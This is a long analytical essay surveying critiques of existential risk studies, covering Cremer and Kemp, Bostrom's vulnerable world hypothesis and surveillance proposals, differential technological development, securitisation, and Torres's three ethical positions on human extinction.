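Whether a disaster is existential depends on how it affects humanity's path over thousands of years or more. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody knows enough to judge that effect. Forecasters struggle to predict economic output a year ahead, and they get population growth wrong even though they know all the essential variables. The effects of a small change may be impossible to predict in a system as complex as human society.

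Whether a danger is labelled a direct risk or a "risk factor" affects what researchers study. Ord gives priority to direct risks over risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it themselves. Cremer and Kemp think that a risk counts as direct when somebody can tell a seemingly complete story in which it kills everyone. This favours speculative dangers such as hostile AI over climate change, for which there is much more data. They want researchers to ask how much climate change adds to the probability of extinction, and by what plausible routes, instead of whether it "is an existential risk".

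Suppose that there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century, that climate change raises it to 15%, and that such a war has a 1% chance of leading to extinction. Climate change then adds 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, to the risk of extinction, even if heat alone could not cause it.

This is a better question, but answering it takes knowledge that they say nobody has. If nobody can tell whether a nuclear war would end humanity, then the 1% in the example is a guess, and so is the answer. Ord's risk factors are also meant to answer a similar question. They call the split between global catastrophes and extinction risks "crude", but keep it in their own four studies. Their objection is a good argument against a yes-or-no label, especially when funders use the label to decide what to ignore, but not against rough estimates, which their own proposal needs.

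Cremer and Kemp do think that historians can identify some long-term trends. They cite Walter Scheidel's argument that wealth inequality within countries keeps growing until a state collapse, pandemic, revolution or mass war reduces it. In his later history of collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that inequality weakened many past states before they fell, and that their fall sometimes left ordinary people better off.

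### Technological determinism and differential development

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path, which people can do little to change. Cremer and Kemp think it underlies much of the techno-utopian approach. Scholars in the field believe that new technologies cause most of the danger, yet they rarely ask how to stop them.

There are several possible reasons for not trying to control technology. Some people may accept Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability. Others argue that competition between states selects for powerful technologies, because any state that refuses one falls behind. Many effective altruists think that controlling technology is a poor use of limited effort. Cremer and Kemp write that the result is the same in every case, but the reasons call for different responses. A treaty with inspections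 could reduce competitive pressure, and a change in public opinion could make a ban much easier.

Critics of the approach offer some evidence that people can control technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supplies. In 1976 an international convention prohibited the hostile use of such methods, and it seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging, but the method may have been easy to control if it was never much use as a weapon.

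Their other main example comes from the early industrial revolution, when water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were plenty of desperate workers. This shows that the best machine is not always adopted, but the owners were still looking for an advantage, so it is poor evidence against the argument from competition.

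The alternative to bans that they question is differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), had already set out an argument for it:

1. Even if people are bound to develop every possible technology in the end, they can still affect when each one arrives.
2. A dangerous technology does less harm if protection against it already exists or soon follows.
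3. People should therefore delay the danger and hasten the protection, so that the gap between them is as short as possible.

Suppose a method for making a deadly virus will be available in 20 years, and a vaccine against any such virus in 30. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each year of the gap, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Delaying the virus by three years and bringing the vaccine forward by five reduces the gap to two years and the risk to about 4%.

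A ban that held everywhere would reduce the risk to zero, but one that failed would leave it at 18%. On these figures, the ban is better only if its chance of holding is above about 78%. Neither policy is always better, which supports Cremer and Kemp's request for evidence but not their suggestion that bans are the simpler option.

Differential development is also practical, since a person can start without the whole world's agreement. Bostrom advises researchers, funders and legislators to stay away from bioweapons and from using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build. He wants them to support better disease monitoring and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

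Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be dangerous. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that the policy makes no sense if every invention comes as a complete surprise, and that it cannot solve a problem that persists because protection against a weapon is much harder to develop than the weapon itself. But a ban also requires foresight, because governments have to know what to ban.

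The two policies also overlap, because slowing dangerous technologies is half of differential development and a ban is one way to slow them. Cremer and Kemp obscure this by misreading Bostrom. They write that he considers it "hardly realistic" and extremely costly to discontinue *certain* technologies, but the passage they quote is about stopping all technological development worldwide. In the next paragraph, he says it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research.

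The mistake affects their argument. They describe a trap in which humanity must either develop dangerous technologies under mass surveillance or stop progress and lose its potential. Bostrom's position allows a third course, in which people give up a few technologies and keep the rest.

Cremer and Kemp have a better case on AI. Ord considers AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledges that delaying or halting its development could reduce the danger. Yet they say he recommends research on aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in line with human values, instead of a moratorium. Aligned AI is a common example of a protective technology, but it is an awkward one because it is itself the kind of powerful machine that people need protection from. However, Ord's book came out in 2020, and calls to slow AI had become much more common by 2026.

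Under their forum post, the commenter who had objected to the 48.6% child mortality of a world without industry also read the paper as a case for degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of the economy. Another commenter replied that stopping one technology is different from stopping all of them. For example, many jurisdictions have banned government use of facial recognition over civil liberties concerns. The first commenter doubted that the authors had a view on better fishhooks, and answered that someone who can tolerate a world without industry leaves very little room for progress.

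Whether such a world is tolerable may depend on one's moral code. But Cremer and Kemp also hold that the field should pay attention to what most people believe, and it is hard to imagine most people accepting a world in which nearly half of all children die. By Cremer and Kemp's own standard, Ord is justified in calling a permanent collapse of this kind a catastrophe.

Another commenter could not see how someone could want to end technological development while opposing global governance. The United States, China and Russia would be unlikely to give up the advantages of new technology unless the others were held to the same promise. This is a serious objection to stopping progress in general, but a much weaker one to banning a few technologies, which states could do by treaty without a world government.

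### Extreme measures and the vulnerable world

Cremer and Kemp worry that people could use the techno-utopian approach to justify almost any harm in the present. They do not accuse most of its supporters of wanting to do so. They point out that Marx never intended communism to justify brutal dictatorships, but Stalin used it for that.

Critics draw much of their evidence from the history of emergency powers. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of sudden nuclear war became the reason for giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack.

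Cremer and Kemp call this habit of using a crisis to reassert authority the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study finding that governments that used more emergency provisions after natural disasters had more deaths, even after controlling for the disasters' size and severity. The finding is suggestive, but a government may also use emergency powers because its response is already going badly.

None of these officials relied on a theory about posthumans, so the history is a good reason to distrust governments that invoke a catastrophe, whatever their philosophy. Cremer and Kemp use Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world to connect the danger with the techno-utopian approach in particular.

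Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close every physics department, but somebody would eventually leak the secret or rediscover it, and nobody could collect all the glass and metal in the world.

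The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

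Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. Mass destruction might become easy for individuals, as in the example with the glass. Powerful states might have strong reasons to strike first. Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a worse version of global warming. An experiment might also have a disastrous result that nobody foresaw or everyone thought too unlikely to matter.

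Deterrence and persuasion would not be enough against the first kind. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He concludes that states might need to watch everybody closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

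Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". One reader on the forum thought this very uncharitable, because Bostrom is describing what a vulnerable world would need and does not claim to know that ours is one. Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he also thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

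*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum post, criticised Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". Another defender replied with a similar correction, quoting Bostrom's statement that the hypothesis is a reason for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability.

In the forum discussion of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer replied that it matters who reads Bostrom and how they understand him, not whether he is speculating. Bostrom published in a policy journal, and the box of policy implications at the top of his paper includes the claim that a general defence against such inventions would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also wrote a magazine article encouraging people with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes.

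Some evidence supports her point about readers. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes from the policy summary directly under the heading "Turnkey Totalitarianism". But the box also suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closely monitored providers of synthetic DNA, which Cremer and Kemp leave out. Another forum reader wanted authors to choose between writing philosophy, with freedom to speculate, and writing a guide to policy, with extreme caution about misuse.

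Cremer and Kemp are wrong to call the panopticon Bostrom's preferred solution, but his defenders make his paper sound more hypothetical than it is. Bostrom argues that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and that a black ball might arrive with little warning. If he is right, waiting for proof could be fatal, so there is some reason to build the system now, even though the world may not be vulnerable.

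The strength of this reason depends on numbers that he does not give. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, that a vulnerable world is certain to face devastation by default, and that surveillance would halve that risk. Surveillance would then lower the overall risk of devastation by five percentage points. If it also created a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, and the tyranny would be as bad as devastation, building it would be a mistake.

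The paper is also weak evidence against the techno-utopian approach in particular. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below an existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people in a world of 8 billion) or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Someone with no interest in posthumans or the far future might accept a great deal of surveillance to save that many lives, so the same argument would remain even if the field gave up all three pillars of the approach.

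### Democracy and people who cannot vote

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss the futures people prefer, and the field to submit its policy recommendations to ordinary citizens for approval. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of democracy, in which a diverse group with equal power both deliberates and votes. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, that diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters can block dangerous policies.

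To support the claim about judgement, they cite Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group can be more accurate than a less diverse one even if each of its members is less accurate. For example, suppose the right answer is 100. Three similar experts guess 110, 112 and 114, so their average is off by 12. Three very different people guess 80, 85 and 133. Each is further off than any of the experts, but their average is 99.3 because their errors nearly cancel.

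Pooling people's judgments works only if their errors point in different directions. It also works better for questions of fact than for questions of value. An assembly might well improve an estimate of the probability of a pandemic, but there may be no correct figure for how much freedom people should give up to prevent one. The better argument for a vote on that question is that the voters will have to live with the result.

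Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy can serve as a fail-safe, on the evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. They also think, surely rightly, that ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a techno-utopia. But the Patriot Act and the president's nuclear powers, two of their main warnings about emergency measures, both come from a democracy. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Voters may therefore be a poor safeguard against measures they support out of fear, even if they are a good one against abstract calculations.

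In her forum post, Cremer applied the same ideas to effective altruism. She wanted the movement to break up its big funders, rely less on technology billionaires and allow more bottom-up control over how it distributes money. One reader pointed out that most of the big funders are private foundations, and asked how "we" would break them up and who "we" were, the same question Cremer and Kemp had put to Ord.

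The commenter Rubi raised the more basic objection that the paper never discusses how a democracy could include future generations. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject catastrophic risks because they could be among the victims. That motive gives voters no reason to reject a policy that benefits everyone alive but kills people in 200 years.

Cremer and Kemp's definition of an elite makes the problem worse. Again following Landemore, they define it as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the wider population would be unlikely to produce. If the wider population includes the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth, then everyone now alive belongs to an elite, because today's 8 billion people are fewer than one in a million of that population and all come from the same century.

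But future people cannot take part in any other system either. The alternative to a vote among the living is a decision by a smaller group of living people who claim to speak for the unborn, though nobody elected them to do so. An assembly could instead assign some members to argue for future generations, and then let everyone vote. Future people would still have no vote, but the other members would have to hear the case for them before deciding.

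## How literary and political theorists describe the field

Scholars of literature and politics have asked whose future the word "humanity" refers to. Most of them work outside existential risk studies, and they tend to treat it as a single school with Bostrom as its spokesman. They argue that by considering humankind as a whole, he overlooks particular peoples and mortal individuals, and that powerful states could use his way of thinking for their own ends.

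### Genocide and Bostrom's grid

The literary scholars Schuster and Woods (2021) begin *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, with the grid in which Bostrom sorts risks by scope and intensity. Bostrom classes genocide as a "local terminal" risk. It destroys a people but not the species, so it falls outside the existential box, along with the world wars, mass enslavement and the Black Death. Schuster and Woods call this callous. They think Bostrom comes dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples, and they find a colonialist attitude in his work.

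Schuster and Woods leave out some important words when they quote Bostrom. He wrote that to call a global risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". In the next sentence he called a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, "extremely horrible events". Schuster and Woods quote the end of that sentence, about humanity's eventual recovery, without the beginning. Bostrom also gave genocide and permanent enslavement the same intensity as extinction, so on the grid genocide differs from extinction only in how many people it reaches.

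Bostrom's defenders can therefore reply that a definition of scope does not rank moral worth. This is right about his 2002 grid but less convincing about his later use of it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that for any fixed probability, existential risks are more serious than all other kinds. He therefore ranks disasters, though not their victims, since he assumes that similar lives have equal value.

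Most people would accept the part of this ranking that puts human extinction above the destruction of one people, since extinction destroys every people. But Bostrom's existential risks also include outcomes in which nobody has to die early. One is a "plateau", where progress levels off far below technological maturity, which he considers comparable in seriousness to extinction. The ranking therefore makes even a peaceful plateau a more serious risk than an equally likely genocide. Bostrom does say that he is working with a simplified version of one class of moral theories, but this consequence is still much harder to defend than the line about "mere ripples" that critics usually quote. Schuster and Woods come close to this point when they object that merely remaining human would count as a failure, but they do not compare that failure with genocide.

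They also criticise a graph of world population on which, as Bostrom remarks, the Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They think he uses it as proof that these events were not existential, but his point is that nobody can grasp an existential catastrophe by picturing the worst events of the last century and making them slightly worse. Still, a graph of world population does hide a great deal. The Holocaust killed about six million Jews, which was about two thirds of the Jews in Europe, but the graph can show only that the world lost roughly a quarter of one per cent of its people.

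Schuster and Woods argue, more interestingly, that genocide does fit Bostrom's definition. People who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. The political theorist Hannah Arendt described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. If that is what genocide does, it permanently reduces humanity's potential.

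Bostrom's definition requires the loss of humanity's potential to be drastic as well as permanent. He would count a totalitarian regime that took over the world and never fell, but not one that collapsed after ten years. Whether a completed genocide counts depends on what that potential consists of. Schuster and Woods quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who writes that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. Someone who finds humanity's potential in the variety of its peoples could reasonably call that a drastic loss, but Bostrom cannot easily do so because he measures potential by posthumanity and technological maturity.

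Schuster and Woods are less convincing when they write that the standard is so high nobody would be left to verify that an event had met it. Bostrom's "crunches" leave survivors. He also counts risks that came to nothing, such as the first atomic test, because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere.

Schuster and Woods have a stronger complaint about what the field reads. Bostrom had compared the number of papers on human extinction with the number on dung beetles. Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020 and found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Their JSTOR search for "human extinction" returned 66,809 results, about half as many as for "extinction" alone, but it probably counted any text that contained both words, so this figure means little. They conclude that the field has ignored a large and relevant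 literature. Historians of genocide know a good deal about how states come to kill on a large scale, and anyone who fears a permanent tyranny could learn from them.

### Whose world ends

For some peoples, the end of the world has already happened. Schuster and Woods cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through most of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of their cultures. People who call today's dangers unprecedented overlook this history and what the survivors learned from it.

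In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular writing on extinction, global catastrophe and ecological collapse by scientists, political scientists and journalists. They argue that these writers aim to secure white futures, whatever they say about humanity. Mitchell and Chaudhury instead recommend the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour, which they consider more just.

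The economist Robin Hanson, one of the people Mitchell and Chaudhury describe, has answered them. In 2008 he had suggested that a refuge against human extinction might include real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society and might have to start again by foraging. The hunter-gatherers and farmers would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully in the refuge". In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson quotes Mitchell and Chaudhury as writing that he "quite literally" proposed to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. He replies that he meant to hire the hunter-gatherers and farmers with their consent, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. A commenter on his post suspected that Mitchell and Chaudhury had taken "disciplined" to mean disciplined by somebody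 else.

Hanson is right about this passage, which contains nothing about force or race. He does assume, without considering what the hunter-gatherers might want, that their descendants would work their way back to farming and then to industry. That is a fair criticism, but a far less serious one than the charge of slavery. More generally, Mitchell and Chaudhury make a claim about motives, which is difficult to prove from published texts. Whyte's argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

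The field's outside critics, like the field itself, do not form a single school, and some of them disagree with Mitchell and Chaudhury. Chipato and Chandler warn that hopeful decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future can themselves reproduce modern ways of governing, disciplining and assimilating people. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among the thinkers who believe that apocalyptic talk leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, and notes that some political theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse.

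### Mortality and the meaning of "existential"

In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. They have in mind the word as existentialist philosophers use it, and in that sense their criticism has some merit. Taken literally, though, the claim is wrong, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord had published a paper on that question six years earlier. Greaves has since surveyed the possible definitions, including whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time.

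Existentialists such as Søren Kierkegaard, Martin Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir start from the experience of a particular person, who has a body, depends on others and will die. Schuster and Woods use this tradition to argue against transhumanism, roughly as follows:

1. People care about themselves, one another and the world because all of these can perish.
2. Transhumanists want technology to free people from this fragility.
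3. If they succeeded, they would destroy the condition that makes care and meaning possible.

The first step is disputable, since a parent's love for a child does not obviously depend on the child being mortal. The second exaggerates what Bostrom expects, since a posthuman might live for a million years but would still die. In 2002 he wrote that even a very successful civilisation would eventually use up the resources within its reach, or see them decay, and that this "may indeed be the best we can hope for".

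Bostrom discusses the eventual end of the universe, but Schuster and Woods miss this and accuse theorists of existential risk of seeming to ignore it. In their first chapter, they quote part of his discussion as an example of his utopian side, but replace the sentence about exhausted resources with an ellipsis.

Schuster and Woods are fairer to the philosopher Ray Brassier, who had already challenged the existentialist view of mortality from the left. Brassier asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as unchangeable. He wants people to remake the human condition in pursuit of social justice, and he opposes what he sees as Bostrom's right-wing version of the same ambition. His position is further evidence that a person can share the transhumanist hope without the rest of the techno-utopian approach. Schuster and Woods answer that changes to the human condition might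 be irreversible, which would deprive later generations of the freedom to revise them.

Another of their sources, Claire Colebrook, accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as the measure by which some lives are better than others, which is close to accusing him of eugenics. His 2013 paper partly supports this, since Bostrom defines humanity there as intelligent life that originated on Earth and doubts that the biological species is what matters. But on the same page he writes that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but is not sufficient, because another intelligent species might replace humans and still lack the qualities people have reason to value.

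Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, is the most useful philosopher Schuster and Woods discuss. In a 1979 book, he argued that because humans can take responsibility, they have a duty to make sure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. His rule was "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He denied that people have any duty to perfect themselves or to abolish suffering. Jonas is a critic of transhumanism, as Schuster and Woods say, but he also gives preventing extinction a very high priority, and his argument doesn't rely on adding up people's well-being.

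They finally draw back from Jonas's "all future time" and suggest that political theorists might do better with a horizon of about 100,000 years. This concedes more to Bostrom than they may have noticed, since even that period could include about 10¹³ lives. They would refuse to add those lives up, but anyone who does could still rank extinction well above most other disasters.

### Technology as a benchmark

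Hecker's (2018) Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, also draws on existentialist philosophy. Hecker describes it as the first systematic attempt to study the field from the standpoint of political thought, and argues that existential risk researchers turn the future into a "technological optimisation problem". In Hecker's view, they judge possible futures against the range of what is technically possible, which makes technology look like humanity's destiny.

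Hecker draws on Heidegger, Arendt and Günther Anders, who all wrote about modern technology in the decades after the Second World War. Heidegger thought of modern technology as a way of seeing, which he called "enframing", in which everything appears as stock for people to order and use, so that a river becomes a supply of power. Arendt observed that scientists had begun new processes in nature, much as people start things in politics, without being able to foresee or undo the results. Anders wrote of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being much less perfect than the machines they have made.

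Bostrom's 2013 paper is a strong example of what Heidegger called enframing. Bostrom recommends technological maturity partly because it would allow a more efficient use of matter, energy, space and time "for the creation of value". The concept fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord less well because their definition sets no technological standard, although they do treat the future as a quantity to increase.

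Arendt's work also suggests that a political theorist would find debate about goals missing from the field. Arendt thought politics exists because many different people have to live together and decide things in common. A researcher who treats the future as an optimisation problem needs to know what to maximise before starting, and that is mostly what citizens argue about. Ord's plan for a Long Reflection leaves room for this argument, but only after humanity has reached safety.

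Hecker also disputes existential risk researchers' view that their field is new and neglected. Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed existential risks, and Bostrom had earlier counted three serious books and one major paper. Hecker replies that philosophers have argued for centuries about technology, human agency and human values, so the subject looks neglected only to someone looking for practical risk analysis. Hecker accepts, however, that some of the field's language and methods are new. Two years later, Beard and Torres met part of this criticism by starting their history long before 2002.

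### Securing humanity

Scholars of security pay more attention to what governments might do in humanity's name. They use the term "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, which then justifies emergency measures. A government securitises migration, for example, when it describes migration as a threat to the nation's existence and suspends the right to asylum. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the "Copenhagen School" developed the idea in the 1990s, mainly with states in mind.

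In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that national security policies can make threats to humanity worse. For example, a state that builds nuclear weapons to protect itself adds to the danger for everyone. He also found serious limits in "human security", which protects individuals. He proposed that policy should protect humankind over many generations, with states and global institutions relying on mutual restraint and resilience as well as their own capabilities. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, Belfield (2023) explained that this approach changes the study of great powers, because scholars who used to count army divisions now have to ask who can destroy the world.

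Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, admire Sears for making the field's ideas about security explicit, but they distrust the idea of securing humanity. Olaf Corry is at the University of Leeds, while Tom Hobson works at CSER, so he is not strictly an outsider. They point out that people have often defined humanity to exclude others, whom they classed as savages and therefore as part of nature. Even when "humanity" includes everyone, the word obscures that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. A powerful state could present its own interests as those of the species.

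Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct, such as a group preparing to release a virus. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible, such as the spread of cheap laboratory equipment. If emergency measures are justified against risks as well as threats, they have no clear stopping point. Hobson and Corry's main example is Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, with its proposals for surveillance.

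Bostrom's 2002 paper would have been better evidence for them. He imagines that one laboratory has developed advanced nanotechnology and that others will soon be able to build robots that could destroy the biosphere. Responsible countries would agree to regulate the technology and press the rest to do the same, using force if persuasion failed. A country's mere decision to go ahead without enough regulation would count as an act of aggression, and the need to save humankind would override its sovereignty. This argument treats a risk as though it were an attack, and it fits the Copenhagen School's description of securitisation almost exactly.

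The same paper contains an example of some countries' interests being presented as those of "humanity". Bostrom writes that technologies which help attack and defence equally are an advantage if they come from countries "we identify as responsible", because they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Humanity as a whole has no such enemies on Earth, so "our" must refer to only some countries.

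But Bostrom also wants to limit any use of force to what is necessary, and suggests compensating the people of the country attacked. He recommends a gradual move from national security, based on each state's own strength, to an international system that prevents arms races. Ideally, everyone would share the costs fairly. This is close to what Sears proposed.

Sears's supporters can also reply that a threat to everyone may need common action. If most countries outlaw a self-replicating weapon but a few keep developing it, nobody is safe. Hobson and Corry do not refute this, and they end with questions for other scholars instead of a proposal. But common action does not have to be emergency action. The 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification was an ordinary treaty, and no government had to claim special powers on behalf of the species.

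Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the danger of nuclear war is an objective threat that has already put humanity in a state of emergency. In his account, the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order over removing the danger. Hobson and Corry had criticised the field for treating risks as plain facts and feared that an emergency would erode normal politics. If Lewis-Jones is right, normal politics already serves the interests of the states that have nuclear weapons.

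### Bostrom as a stand-in for the field

Outside critics have good reason to start with Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp write that the most popular definitions of existential risk are still his or very similar ones. But these critics often generalize from his papers to "the field" without checking whether other researchers agree with him.

Schuster and Woods acknowledge that most scholars in the field prefer the broader idea of global catastrophic risk, but write that Bostrom's position remains prominent. Their first example is Ord, who they say includes a "plateau" in his central definition, though the definition they quote mentions only the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their other example is Torres, whom they quote on using the resources of the cosmos to create astronomical amounts of value. By the time their book came out, Torres had worked on the first draft of *Democratising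 Risk* and was becoming one of longtermism's fiercest opponents.

*Calamity Theory* also says that researchers look for quick and dramatic dangers and neglect "slow violence", the gradual environmental damage that mostly harms the poor. This is a fair description of Bostrom's 2002 paper. But others in the field had already criticized the same habit, Liu and colleagues in 2018 and Kuhlemann in 2019, and *Calamity Theory* gives no indication of this.

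Gleiberman makes a similar mistake about effective altruism, describing it as an ideological project that mainly aims to steer research and policy on new technologies. Gleiberman says its founders came from an online subculture that formed around Bostrom, Hanson and other transhumanists, but Ord says he came to effective altruism through work on global poverty.

Critics who treat Bostrom as the whole field also lose potential allies. A CSER researcher who studies how famines spread may dislike the "mere ripples" line as much as Schuster and Woods do, and may know of evidence that would improve their argument. Hobson, for example, argued against securing humanity while employed at one of the institutes that outsiders tend to group into a single school.

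## Three ethical positions on human extinction

Most of Bostrom's critics agree with him that human extinction would be bad, but they often disagree with him about why. The first part of Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) is a history of the idea that humans could die out. In the second part, on ethics, Torres sorts views on why extinction would be bad into three positions, according to what each adds to the obvious point that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible.

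### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres (2023) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event in which humans die out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Torres mentions friends who are not afraid of being dead, since they won't be around to worry about it, and a person can feel the same way about humanity being extinct.

Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or die early. Torres called this the "default view" in 2023 and later renamed it the "consensus view". The three positions differ over whether anything is missing from it:

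- On **equivalence views**, nothing is. Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, and the absence of people afterwards is neither good nor bad.
- On **further-loss views**, Being Extinct is an additional loss, on top of any harm that Going Extinct causes.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, even if Going Extinct would be dreadful.

Kuhlemann's "normative" and "futurist" perspectives are close to the first two, but she has no counterpart to the third.

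The best-known argument for a further-loss view is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace with two nuclear wars. Finneron-Burns defends an equivalence view about right and wrong. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot object to a principle, so if extinction did no involuntary harm to anyone alive, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it, and it would not be wrong.

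David Benatar is the most famous defender of antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. His argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) compares existing with never existing:

1. If a person exists, there is pain, which is bad, and pleasure, which is good.
2. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it.
3. The absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it.
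4. Existing therefore has an advantage and a drawback, while never existing has an advantage and no drawback.

The dispute is mainly about steps 2 and 3. If the absence of pain can be good without anybody to enjoy it, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody misses it. Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains the common belief that people have a duty not to create a child who will only suffer but no duty to create a happy one. An equivalence theorist can explain this belief more simply, because creating the miserable child harms somebody, while nobody is harmed if the happy child is never created.

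### Parfit's comparison

Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He then asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. Schubert and colleagues found that most people choose the first difference, but Parfit thought the second was very much greater.

In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million survivors. The second war kills all 8 billion. Suppose the survivors of the first war recover completely and 10¹⁶ people live after them, which is Bostrom's low estimate if humanity stays on Earth.

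| | From peace to 99% dead | From 99% to 100% dead | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | 7.92 billion deaths | 80 million deaths | The first step is 99 times as bad |
| **Further loss, adding up lives** | 7.92 billion deaths | 80 million deaths, and 10¹⁶ people never live | The second step is about 1.3 million times as bad |
| **Pro-extinctionist** | 7.92 billion deaths | 80 million deaths, but nobody suffers afterwards | The first step is bad, and the state after the second is an improvement |

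An equivalence theorist can give some extra weight to the last deaths. Torres argues that people who knew everyone was about to die would suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, since nobody could comfort them by saying it wasn't the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler likewise expects that many people who learned of imminent extinction would stop caring about much of what gives their lives value. But even if each of the last 80 million deaths counts double, the first step is still about 50 times as bad as the second.

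Parfit's ranking, like Kuhlemann's futurist perspective, assumes that the survivors recover. If they had only an even chance of recovering, each step would remove half of the expected future, and someone who adds up future lives would judge the two steps almost equally bad.

The pro-extinctionist row doesn't show a difficulty with the position, which is that it can imply total war is better than peace. Suppose that being born harms each future person only a hundredth as much as an early death harms someone alive. Preventing 10¹⁶ births would then avoid as much harm as 10¹⁴ early deaths would cause, far more than the harm from the 8 billion deaths in the war.

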